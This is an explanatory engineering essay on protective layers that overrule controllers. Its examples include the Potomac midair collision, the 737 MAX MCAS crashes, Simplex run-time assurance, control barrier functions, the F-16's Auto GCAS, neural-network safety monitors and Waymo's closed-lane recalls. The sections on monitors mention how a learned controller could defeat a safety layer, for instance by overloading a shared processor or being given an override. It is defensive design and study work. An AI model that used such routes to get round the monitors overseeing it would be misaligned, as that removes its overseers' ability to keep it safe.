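The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found no evidence that the helicopter's structure, rotors, flight controls or engines had failed. Several safeguards should have kept the two aircraft apart.

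| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| The helicopter route, with a 200-foot ceiling | At that height over the shoreline, a helicopter had only about 75 feet of clearance below airliners approaching runway 33. |
| Altimeters | Small errors, each within its permitted tolerance, added up. The crew probably saw a height about 100 feet too low and thought they were under the ceiling. |
| Visual separation, in which pilots look out for the other aircraft and avoid it | The instructor pilot twice reported the airliner in sight. At the first report he had probably picked out a different aircraft. |
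| Radio | Poor reception hid the airliner's change of runway from the helicopter crew. Later, one of them pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction to pass behind it. |
| The tower's conflict alert | It sounded 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later the controller asked the helicopter whether it had the airliner in sight. |
| The airliner's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) | It announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. By design, it gives no instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is descending below 900 feet. |
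| Position broadcasts from the helicopter (ADS-B Out) | Wrong settings kept the transponder from sending them. This made no difference, since the tower had the helicopter on radar and the airliner could not receive the broadcasts. |
| Tablets in the helicopter | Their traffic display could have given a warning 48 seconds before the collision. Army pilots seldom watched it on these routes, and their helmets could not relay its sound. |

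These safeguards were much less independent than the length of the list suggests, because a single mistaken identification of the airliner could weaken three of them. When the instructor reported the airliner in sight, the controller approved visual separation, which made the helicopter crew responsible for avoiding it. The airliner's pilots could hear the controller's side of the exchange. If they were listening, it would have reassured them that the helicopter crew had seen them, just as their own system was warning them of traffic.

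False alarms had also shaped the safeguards. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts, and the system presents a minor conflict the same way as an imminent collision. The designers of TCAS suppressed its instructions at low altitude partly because they would otherwise interrupt many normal approaches. As a result, the airliner could not receive these instructions in the part of the flight where it collided with the helicopter.

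The Black Hawk's spare engine, pumps and generators could not help, because the helicopter had not lost any of the functions they back up. A second altimeter doesn't help either if its permitted errors are as large as the first's. The Army has since warned pilots that the stub wings that carry external fuel tanks increase the altimeter error. Hanks and colleagues had already noted in 1983 that the same wings worsened the airspeed errors.

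The NTSB listed the route's placement first in its statement of probable cause, along with the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to review the route and act on warnings. It also blamed overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, the overloaded tower, and the Army's failure to teach pilots about altimeter errors. The danger had been visible in the data, with helicopters on this route and the one leading into it coming within 500 feet of airliners 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025.

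Better equipment might still have prevented the collision. In simulations, a newer avoidance system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near-collision by more than 90 percent. It would have helped by managing the distance between the aircraft, which duplicate parts inside either one could not do.

### When the protection causes the accident

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, the engpine casings generate extra lift, which makes it too easy to pull the nose up further. Boeing added an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

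The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In Boeing's original design, MCAS also required a high acceleration reading before it acted, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees. When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it dropped the acceleration requirement and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots had countered it, so the movements could add up.

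On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which also crashed, killing 157 people.

In each accident, a sensor gave false readings, but the engines and control surfaces worked, and the false readings alone need not have caused a crash. MCAS issued powerful commands based on those readings, as its specification required. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds, although MCAS was not described in their manuals. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, acts only once for each event, and cannot overpower a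 pilot who pulls back on the column.

Both the early Black Hawk stabilator and MCAS could lower the nose in response to a false reading. The Black Hawk's designers included two channels and a comparison between them from the start, which protected against a fault in one channel but not against airflow that caused the probes to give false readings.

A protective layer needs enough authority to overcome a dangerous command, and with that authority it can also give one. Suppose a controller would cause *c* crashes per million flight hours by itself, and the layer prevents a share *s* of them. Suppose also that the layer intervenes wrongly *w* times per million hours, and that a share *h* of those interventions causes a crash. The total is then

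*c*(1 − *s*) + *wh*

In an invented example, a controller would cause 100 crashes per million hours without the safety layer. The layer prevents 99 percent of them, but it also intervenes wrongly 100 times, and one in 20 of those interventions causes a crash. The total falls from 100 to 6, so the layer is clearly worth having. But if engineers then improve the controller until it would cause only one crash per million hours, the same layer raises the total from 1 to about 5, because its wrongful interventions still cause five crashes. A layer that was justified for an immature controller can therefore become the main danger once the controller is good.

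MCAS probably added more risk than it removed. Airline pilots rarely fly at the angles of attack for which Boeing added it, so it had few chances to help, but a faulty sensor could activate it on any flight.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-program experiment with John Knight, has built a general theory around accidents like these. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that safety is a problem of control rather than of reliability. A system is safe as long as something enforces its safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. The controller that enforces them may be a program, a pilot or a government agency. It acts on its picture of the situation, and accidents often follow when that picture is wrong.

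Leveson's method asks engineers to take each command that a controller can give and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe:

1. The controller does not give a command that is needed. The tower at Washington never sent either crew a proper safety alert.
2. It gives a command that is dangerous in the circumstances, as MCAS did.
3. It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order. Heavy smoothing makes the stabilator flatten late.
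4. It stops too soon or continues too long. On Tiran, the stabilator stayed down after the hover had ended.

None of these requires a broken part. One of the book's main examples involves Black Hawks. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two Black Hawks over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and the crew of the radar aircraft that was supposed to coordinate the flights did not stop the attack. The Black Hawk crews did not know they had to change their identification code inside the no-fly zone, so they were still transmitting the code used outside it. A fault tree of the helicopter would not have included this accident.

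Component analysis is still needed alongside the study of organizations, because parts do break and finding out which ones matter has prevented many accidents. In April 1985 a rotor-blade spindle failed on a Black Hawk at Fort Rucker and killed three soldiers, which led to a $20 million redesign, according to UPI. A month earlier, a missing bolt had jammed the controls of another Black Hawk and killed 12.

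Component analysis also lets an engineer estimate how often a pump fails and decide whether a second one is worth its weight. Leveson's method lists unsafe commands and the conditions that would lead to them, but it gives no probabilities and cannot show that the list is complete. It is also easier to explain a collision afterwards as a failure of control than to identify the one dangerous route beforehand among many that look similar.

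Leveson's method includes broken parts among the reasons a control action may go wrong, but she rejects the inference that reliable parts make a system safe. The 2025 collision supports her on that point. Someone who checked only the helicopter's parts would have had no reason to ground it that evening. A protective layer needs both a check of its parts and Leveson's kind of analysis, since its sensors can fail and its correct commands can also be dangerous.

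### Black Hawks that fly themselves

In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and send electrical commands to the actuators, replacing mechanical rods and cables. The Army dropped its plan for a fly-by-wire UH-60M, but fly-by-wire has returned in aircraft that don't need a pilot.

Sikorsky presented the S-70UAS U-Hawk in 2025. It is a converted UH-60L with doors and a loading ramp in the nose instead of a cockpit. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Sikorsky Converts Black Hawk into U-Hawk Autonomous Helicopter* reports that a fly-by-wire system replaced the conventional flight controls and works with MATRIX, Sikorsky's autonomy system. An operator enters mission goals on a tablet, and MATRIX makes the flight plan. Sikorsky built the prototype in ten months and expected it to fly in 2026.

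Near Earth Autonomy, a company in Pittsburgh, has developed the RUC-60, a Black Hawk that can fly with or without a pilot. On 19 November 2026 it flew from an airport in Tennessee, followed the terrain at 300 feet and changed course around obstacles detected with *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. Operators more than 45 nautical miles away ordered it to hold its position. A company executive told AIN that the two safety pilots aboard did not have to intervene (*Near Earth Autonomy’s RUC-60 Black Hawk Avoids Obstacles in Autonomous Test*, 2026). The company expects to fly it without anyone aboard in late 2027 or 2028.

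According to Lockheed Martin's *BLACK HAWK® Next* (2026), Sikorsky also plans to give crewed Black Hawks MATRIX, engines with up to 50 percent more power and a new digital architecture. More power would make it easier to fly on one engine, but Sikorsky also wants the helicopter to carry more, which would use some of the extra power.

| Protection from the 1970s | In the uncrewed conversions |
|---|---|
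| Two engines, self-sealing tanks, gearboxes that run without oil, damage-tolerant blades | They presumably survive, since neither company describes changes to them. |
| Two pilots with separate controls | The U-Hawk has none. The RUC-60 can still carry pilots. |
| Thick control rods, joints with three pivots, spring-loaded tail cables | Electronics replace the conventional controls in the U-Hawk, presumably including these. The public accounts of the RUC-60 do not describe its control runs. |
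| The pilot as the last backup | Software or a remote operator has to take over the job. |

Fly-by-wire can make the controls less vulnerable to bullets, because designers can route several sets of wires through different parts of the airframe, which was impractical with rods and cables. But every command depends on electrical power and on software that may have the same fault in every computer. Radio interference also becomes more dangerous. In the 1980s, interference could move the stabilator, but the pilot still had a mechanical path to the rotor servos.

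Removing the pilots takes them out of danger and eliminates some human errors, including disorientation in dust. But pilots also do work that is easy to overlook on a diagram of the helicopter. They close off a leaking servo stage, notice faults that set off no warning, set the stabilator by hand, and choose how to land without tail rotor control. Engineers must automate each of these tasks, assign it to someone on the ground, or accept losing the aircraft when the need arises.

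A remote operator cannot be the only backup. Ryan (2026), in *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance*, reports that Near Earth is developing the RUC-60 to fly without continuous communications, so it may have to deal with a failure while out of contact. The system could do without its safety pilots on one day of planned exercises in November, but those flights did not show how it would handle a leaking servo or a stabilator stuck in the hover position.

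None of these public accounts states whether any part of MATRIX or of Near Earth's system is learned. Mobility Engineering Technology refers only to cameras, sensors and algorithms, and AIN describes the lidar but not how the software interprets its measurements. Software can find a line of trees in lidar data with geometric rules or with a trained neural network, and the helicopter might fly the same path over the trees in either case. The flights are therefore evidence that a computer can fly a Black Hawk around obstacles, but not that a learned controller can do so safely.

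## Designing a layer that can overrule the learned controller

Engineers design a protective layer by starting from the accident and working back towards the controller:

1. Write down the unsafe states.
2. Choose a backup controller.
3. Compute the recoverable set, the states from which that backup can still keep the system out of danger.
4. Set the rule for switching to the backup.
5. Decide how the learned controller gets control back.

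The first three steps don't involve the learned controller. A team can retrain it without recalculating the recoverable set, because that set depends only on the vehicle and the backup. But the team does have to check again for causes of failure that the learned controller and the safety layer share.

### An argument that needs no trust in the main controller

The best-known design of this kind is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, lists the architecture's three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple and highly reliable one to fall back on, and the logic that checks and switches. ASTM F3269, an industry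 standard for aircraft, divides run-time assurance into similar parts.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. Suppose a system has a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. It is easy to check whether a list is in order and still contains the same items. The system keeps a copy of the original list, runs the fast program under a time limit and checks the result. If the check fails, it runs the slow program on the copy, so the final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

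A flight command is harder to check, because nobody can take it back once the aircraft has moved. The monitor therefore checks where the command would lead. The safety argument has three parts:

- The aircraft starts inside the recoverable set.
- At each control step, the monitor predicts the state that the learned controller's command would produce. If that state is in the recoverable set, the monitor allows the command, and the aircraft is still recoverable one step later.
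- Otherwise the backup takes over from the present state, which is recoverable, and keeps the aircraft safe.

This holds at every step, so it holds for the whole flight. The reasoning is the same whether the learned controller is a good neural network, a random number generator or a program that an attacker has altered.

With this layer in place, safety depends on the monitor's measurements and predictions, the backup and the actuators, rather than on the learned controller. The learned controller must also be unable to affect the layer except through its commands. For example, a neural network that overloads a shared processor can stop the monitor from running without issuing a bad command.

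Sha's reasoning differs from that behind the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where any protection would have come from differences between versions. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarizes Sha's conclusion that reliability depends on a simple, reliable core, not on the degree of diversity. Splitting a development budget between several versions can make a system more or less reliable, depending on the architecture. Simplex does not use voting between its controllers, and its backup has to do only the small part of the job that keeps the system safe.

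### Writing down what is unsafe

A safety layer guards only against the states its designers listed. Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested this in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* by giving faulty high-level commands to a vehicle in a driving simulator. Different commands made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or waste its fuel allowance, all of which can happen without a collision.

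A Simplex layer that watched for collisions and road edges detected none of these faults in 108 runs. The vehicle completed its mission in 44 percent of runs, the same as with no layer. A monitor that also predicted how each command would affect checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel raised the completion rate to 73 percent and halved the violations of restricted areas.

The planner in these runs followed written rules and the faults were artificial, so the percentages don't predict how a learned planner would perform. The runs still show that the Simplex layer could work properly throughout and be useless against these faults. Missing a checkpoint may be harmless, but entering a restricted area could be dangerous if it is a crowded street or an airliner's approach path.

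Each added rule needs a measurement, and a wrong measurement can trigger an unnecessary intervention. A rule such as "Keep away from people" requires something that can recognize people, which usually means putting learned perception inside the safety layer.

### Choosing the backup

The simplest backup is to stop, if the system can. A delivery robot can stand still on the pavement, but a helicopter in cruise has to keep flying until it can land. A backup that levels off and climbs may be enough to keep the helicopter from hitting the ground, but not to get it home.

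Many design methods guarantee only that the backup will recover the system eventually. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) require recovery within a set time and look for the backup that can achieve this from the largest region of states. The time limit matters if the backup runs on a battery or there is a hill ahead.

Engineers also have to be able to analyze the backup, and they sometimes give up performance for that. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety layer for a wheeled delivery robot, with a backup that steers towards a point further along the path. In the standard version of this method, the robot's speed and the distance to that point depend on each other. The researchers removed this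 loop because it would have made their calculated error bounds grow.

They also compared backups at different speeds. They had divided the possible states into small regions, and the best backup at 1 metre per second could recover from 752 of them, compared with 664 for the best at 1.5 metres per second. A faster backup returns to the path sooner but gives the learned controller less room before the layer has to act.

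### The height at which the layer must act

Suppose a helicopter is descending at 10 metres per second towards its minimum allowed height, and its backup can slow the descent at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. By the same calculation as for the unmanned aircraft, the helicopter descends 5 metres during the delay and another 16.7 metres while stopping, so the layer must act at least 21.7 metres above the minimum.

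This calculation assumes that the descent stays steady during the half second. But the learned controller may still be in charge then, and it may be doing the wrong thing. If it can speed up the descent by *b* metres per second squared during the delay *t*, and the height reading can be wrong by *e* metres, the layer has to act at a height of

*vt* + ½*bt*² + (*v* + *bt*)²/2*a* + *e*

where *v* is the rate of descent and *a* is the deceleration that the backup can produce. With *b* at 2 metres per second squared, the helicopter falls 5.25 metres during the delay and is descending at 11 metres per second when the backup takes hold. Stopping from there takes 20.2 metres, for a total of 25.4. A possible height error of 5 metres raises it to 30.4.

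Each allowance makes the layer safer but also makes it intervene more often. To see how much more often, suppose the learned controller usually levels off by itself, slowing at the same 3 metres per second squared. Suppose also that the height at which it starts levelling off is normally distributed, with a mean of 35 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres.

| What the calculation allows for | The layer acts at | Interventions per 10,000 descents |
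|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance only | 16.7 m | 1 |
| Also a half-second delay | 21.7 m | about 40 |
| Also the learned controller speeding up the descent | 25.4 m | about 280 |
| Also a 5 m height error | 30.4 m | about 1,800 |

In this example, the controller would break the limit about once in 10,000 descents without the layer, so nearly all of the 1,800 interventions are unnecessary. But a team cannot drop the last allowance, because if the altimeter reads 5 metres too high when the controller dives, a layer set to act at 25.4 metres will let the helicopter sink 5 metres below the floor.

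Better equipment reduces interventions without reducing safety. Cutting the delay by more than half, to 0.2 seconds, lowers the last figure in the table to 25.1 metres. A backup that can slow the descent at 4 metres per second squared lowers it to 25.4 metres, as would an altimeter with no error. The team can choose the cheapest of these. They could also keep the full margin and train the controller to level off 10 metres higher. This would leave about 18 interventions per 10,000 descents, but it would make every approach more cautious.

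### Recoverable sets with more dimensions

One formula is enough when only height and descent rate matter. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, worked with a pendulum that balances upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. Its state has four numbers, the angles of the arm and the pendulum and the speed at which each is changing. They approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid, the four-dimensional version of a squashed ball, and defined it by

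*x*ᵀ*Px* < 1

Here *x* is the list of four numbers, measured from the balanced position, and *P* is a grid of weights that an optimization program computes to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. The left-hand side is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor can calculate it in less than half a microsecond.

Nesti and colleagues tested the ellipsoid by simulating the backup from points along its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent. The backup recovered every time, but they note that sampling of this kind cannot give an absolute guarantee.

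Jäger and colleagues start with an ellipsoid and extend it, because an ellipsoid is symmetrical and the true recoverable set may not be. They divide the other states into boxes, and for each box they calculate bounds on every path the robot could take under the backup's control. If all of those paths stay within a metre of the route and end inside the ellipsoid, they add the box to the recoverable set. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, up to a fixed depth. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each of the 24 backups they tried.

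They also repeat the calculation for different bends in the route. On the road, the monitor needs only the boxes recoverable for the bends just ahead. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single set valid on every possible bend would.

Engineers prefer to underestimate the set of safe states, because an overestimate causes accidents, whereas an underestimate causes needless interventions. Much of the mathematics is meant to reduce those interventions.

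### Switching over and handing back

The monitor should test the predicted state, not the current one. Nesti and colleagues point out that a single bad command could carry the pendulum from inside the estimated safe set to outside the real one before the monitor checked again. They left the prediction out to save processor time, since their estimated set, an ellipsoid, was much smaller than the real one and the problem never arose in their experiments. That risk is reasonable with a laboratory pendulum, but a helicopter can lose several metres of height between a check and the backup taking over.

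If the layer returned control as soon as the aircraft was back inside the recoverable set, control could switch between the two controllers many times a second. The usual remedy is to leave a gap between the threshold for taking control and the threshold for returning it. The pendulum's backup takes over when the calculated number reaches 1 and keeps control until that number falls below 0.1.

The gap prevents rapid switching but does not fix the learned controller. Suppose the helicopter's backup stops the descent, climbs to 60 metres and hands back to a controller that is still commanding a downward acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The helicopter will reach the limit again in about five seconds. The layer can keep intervening, but the helicopter will descend and climb repeatedly until it runs out of fuel. A designer can count the handovers and leave the backup in charge after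 the third, for example, or require a person to approve the return. Nesti and colleagues required human approval on a wheeled rover, where an operator has to acknowledge each safety stop.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A layer can also leave the learned controller in charge and alter its commands just enough to make them safe. Many designs of this kind use a *control barrier function*, written *h*(*x*), which assigns a number to each state *x*. The number is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows a command *u* only if

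*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

The symbol *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* would change under that command, and *α* is a positive constant the designer chooses. Far from the edge, *h* is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. Close to the edge, *h* can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all, so the system can approach the edge but not cross it. If the learned controller's command breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest command that satisfies it.

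Height alone would not work as *h* for the helicopter. The rate at which height changes depends on the present speed, and a command to accelerate does not alter that speed instantly, so the condition would put no limit on the command. A better choice is the spare height, the height above the floor *z* minus the stopping distance:

*h* = *z* − *v*²/2*a*

If the downward acceleration is *d*, then *ḣ* is −*v*(1 + *d*/*a*), and the condition becomes

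*d* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

The table applies this to the same helicopter, descending at 10 metres per second with a backup deceleration of 3.

| Height above the floor | Spare height *h* | Greatest downward acceleration allowed if *α* = 0.5 | If *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 33.3 m | 2.0 m/s² | 7.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 23.3 m | 0.5 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 30 m | 13.3 m | −1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 16.7 m | 0 | −3.0 m/s² | −3.0 m/s² |

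A negative figure means that the helicopter has to slow its descent. If the learned controller commands 2 metres per second squared at a height of 40 metres, a filter with *α* at 0.5 reduces the command to 0.5 metres per second squared. A filter with *α* at 1 leaves the command unchanged, but has to brake harder lower down. The example ignores delay and height error, but a real design would have to subtract an allowance for both from the spare height.

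Full braking always satisfies the condition here, so above the floor the filter always has at least one allowed command. Finding an *h* with this property is hard for more complicated systems. Adhikary and Dey describe the search as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Filtering usually disturbs the mission less than switching, because it leaves the learned controller mostly in control. Jäger and colleagues chose switching anyway. A filter has to solve an optimization problem at every control step, and for some vehicles nobody can guarantee that the calculation will finish in time. When two safety rules conflict, there may be no allowed command. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can turn the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the actuators. A switching monitor only has to look up whether a state is in the recoverable set, but when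 it switches, the vehicle loses everything the learned controller was doing well.

A filter still needs a backup for when it can't find an answer, so the two methods work best together. Averaging the two controllers' commands can be dangerous, because if one steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into the tree.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

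The US Air Force has had a protective layer around human pilots since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths come from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. This can happen when pilots are disoriented, absorbed in a target, or unconscious after a tight turn.

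The system fits the five steps easily. The unsafe states are those where the aircraft touches the terrain. The backup rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that a computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position, its known performance and a stored digital map, and starts the recovery when that path touches the terrain profile. The recovery continues until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and the pilot can override it.

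The system can wait so long because it pulls up so hard. Assuming a steady upward acceleration, an F-16 descending at 150 metres per second needs about 290 metres to stop its descent. A pull-up at twice the force of gravity would take about 1,150 metres, so the system would have to interrupt a great deal of ordinary low flying.

The designers of the collision-avoidance system put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command also lists the requirement that the system activate only when necessary ahead of the requirement that it prevent collisions. This order makes sense because a pilot who finds the system a nuisance may turn it off and lose its protection.

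On 2 December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that Israel would fit the American ground collision avoidance system to its own F-16s. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The same numbers appear on a Lockheed Martin page that still describes the F-35's June 2019 installation as upcoming, so the public count may be well out of date.

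Twelve saves in twelve years is about one a year, across a fleet that Lockheed Martin puts at more than 600 aircraft. If each aircraft flew 200 hours a year, that would be one save in about 120,000 flight hours. A system that intervened needlessly once in 1,000 hours would then bother pilots 120 times for every crash it prevented, which helps explain the order of the priorities.

The system cannot prevent every crash. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop it, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths of this kind. AFRL also acknowledges that the system depends on GPS and the digital terrain database, so a wrong position or a map error could make it fail.

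The system's failures are harder to count than its saves. Two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes into the sea and the ground in November and December 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force had begun fitting the system only that September, and the magazine presents the deaths as examples of the problem the system was meant to solve, so they are not evidence that a working system failed. Without a count of failures, nobody can calculate a success rate from the twelve saves. Even with no failures, twelve saves would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

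### A pilot is not a neural network

Auto GCAS is still the best operational evidence that a simple layer can prevent crashes by overruling a capable controller. Its trigger depends on the aircraft and the terrain and uses no model of what the pilot is thinking. One of the pilots it saved was an unconscious student. In principle, it would pull up at the same point if a neural network were flying.

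Pilots try to avoid the ground and need the system only in rare lapses, but an immature learned controller might need it every day. The controller might hold the wrong command throughout the delay, which is why the helicopter calculation allows for a faster descent. Its mistakes may also cluster where the layer is weakest, because engineers may have trained it on the same terrain database that the layer uses, whereas a pilot's blackouts are unrelated to errors in that database.

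The student woke up during the pull-up and helped complete it, but a learned controller that returns to the situation it mishandled is likely to give the same command again. The designer therefore has to plan the handover more carefully than the F-16's engineers did.

A pilot who can see that the layer is wrong can override it, which gives some protection against a failure like that of MCAS. Giving the learned controller the same override would defeat the purpose of the layer. On an aircraft with nobody aboard, the designer has to either give the override to a remote operator or leave it out and compensate by making the layer less likely to intervene harmfully.

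The learned controller is easier to protect than a pilot in one respect, because it won't turn the system off, as an annoyed pilot might. Engineers can therefore use wider margins than pilots would tolerate, and the only drawback is lower performance.

Engineers have begun to bring the two cases together. In 2023 and 2024, AI algorithms flew the X-62A, an experimental aircraft derived from the F-16, against a human-piloted F-16. *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept* (Bailey, 2026) reports that AI has since flown the X-62A in intercepts and that a companion programme tested "enhanced autonomy safety rules" on the same aircraft. A record of interventions from such flights would be much better evidence about learned controllers than any number of rescues of human pilots.

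### Layers around neural networks

For now, the most detailed results come from small machines. Nesti and colleagues built layers around two neural networks, one that balanced the pendulum and one that drove the rover down a corridor. In both systems, the network and the layer ran on one chip, and a small supervisory program called a *hypervisor* kept them apart. The layer had its own memory and processor cores, and only it could control the motors. On the pendulum, the monitor also switched to the backup if the network's output arrived late.

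When someone pushed the pendulum hard enough to disrupt the network, the backup rebalanced the pendulum and then returned control to the network. On the rover, the layer worked more like a filter. It limited the speed to 1.5 metres per second as an obstacle got closer, then to 1, and then stopped the rover. The rover stopped in time when the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of it. They also doubled the network's output to imitate an attack, and the rover still finished the course, with the layer limiting its speed where the walls were close.

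The network could not normally command more than 1 metre per second, so the two speed limits had no effect in ordinary runs. The experimenters kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about 2 metres wide. These zones were adequate at the network's normal speed, but that makes the layer's safety depend partly on a limit built into the network.

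The rover's layer and network also used the same lidar distances, so separate processor cores do not protect against lidar errors. If the lidar failed to detect a glass door, for example, the network could steer the rover into it and the layer would not intervene.

The protective layer took up one of four processor cores on the pendulum and two on the rover. The pendulum has to receive a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest exchange with the network took 3.98 milliseconds. Nesti and colleagues found that dividing the sensors and ports between the two sides made the rover much harder to design and debug.

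Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot shows how much a machine can differ from its description in a proof. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path. The experimenters repeatedly sabotaged the main controller (in simulation, by reversing its steering) and measured how far the robot strayed with the safety layer working. The monitor made a prediction every 0.05 seconds, and they varied how many of these steps it looked ahead.

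| Steps the monitor looked ahead | Largest deviation in a detailed simulation | Largest deviation of the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 3.3 m | 5.4 to 11.4 m |
| 5 | 1.0 to 1.2 m | 1.3 to 2.3 m |
| 10 | 0.7 to 0.8 m | 0.6 to 1.1 m |
| 15 | 0.4 to 0.5 m | 0.4 to 0.7 m |

(The ranges cover different backups and, for the real robot, different bends.)

In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one step ahead kept the robot within the limit, with a largest deviation of 0.98 metres in 4,000 runs. With the same rule, the real robot went more than 5 metres off its path. The proof was correct about the equations, but the equations left out things like wheel slip and motor delay. Only the version that looked 15 steps ahead kept the real robot within the limit in every combination of backup and bend.

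Looking further ahead makes the layer act earlier, so it works like the extra metres in the helicopter example. Jäger and colleagues found the right number of steps by trial and error, which they call a heuristic, and would prefer to include the missing physics in the proof. Until someone does, only the tests support the guarantee for the real robot.

The experimenters then let a neural network, trained to imitate recordings of a human driver, drive the robot along an outdoor track. In three runs the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres, and the layer intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. This count excludes interventions at the start and end of the route, which the experimenters attributed to breaks in the path data. They set the monitor to look 12 steps ahead; 10 steps had sometimes failed, and 15 had not. They report no runs without the layer, so the network might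 have stayed within a metre unaided.

The layer's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available. The main drawback was restricted movement. With the 15-step setting, the robot never used more than 0.7 metres of the 1 metre it was allowed. On the tightest bend, the faster backup also kept control for an average of 12.7 seconds per intervention, compared with 2.8 for the slower one, because it took longer to reach a state where it could hand over control. This difference would matter to a delivery company if the layer had to intervene on every corner.

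## Where learned and adaptive controllers break the model

In the component-failure model, accidents begin with a broken part. But a learned controller can give a dangerous command even when every part is working, because it handles some situations badly.

### The same mistake in every car

Once training has finished and the numbers are fixed, a neural network normally gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It has no failure rate of its own, only situations that it gets wrong, and the rate depends on how often those situations come up:

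errors per million miles = *n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + *n*₃*q*₃ + …

Here *n* is the number of times a kind of situation arises in a million miles, and *q* is the fraction of those times that the controller makes an error. If a car meets ten closed lanes per million miles and drives into one of them, closed lanes add one error per million miles. In a summer with three times as many roadworks, they add three, even though the car has not changed.

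Waymo, which runs several thousand driverless taxis in the United States, had trouble with closed lanes throughout 2026. The company described the spring incidents to the federal road safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the autumn incidents, as does *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), which covers a later recall.

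| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on every vehicle capable of driverless operation and began returning to freeways. |
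| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo recorded eight more closed-lane incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. |
| 9 November | Three more incidents followed. |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. |

Waymo estimated that all 3,871 driving systems in the spring recall had the defect. The November recall covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

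Seven failures of the same kind in one area on one day would be extremely unlikely if cars failed independently, as worn pumps do, but unsurprising if many copies of one program pass similar cones.

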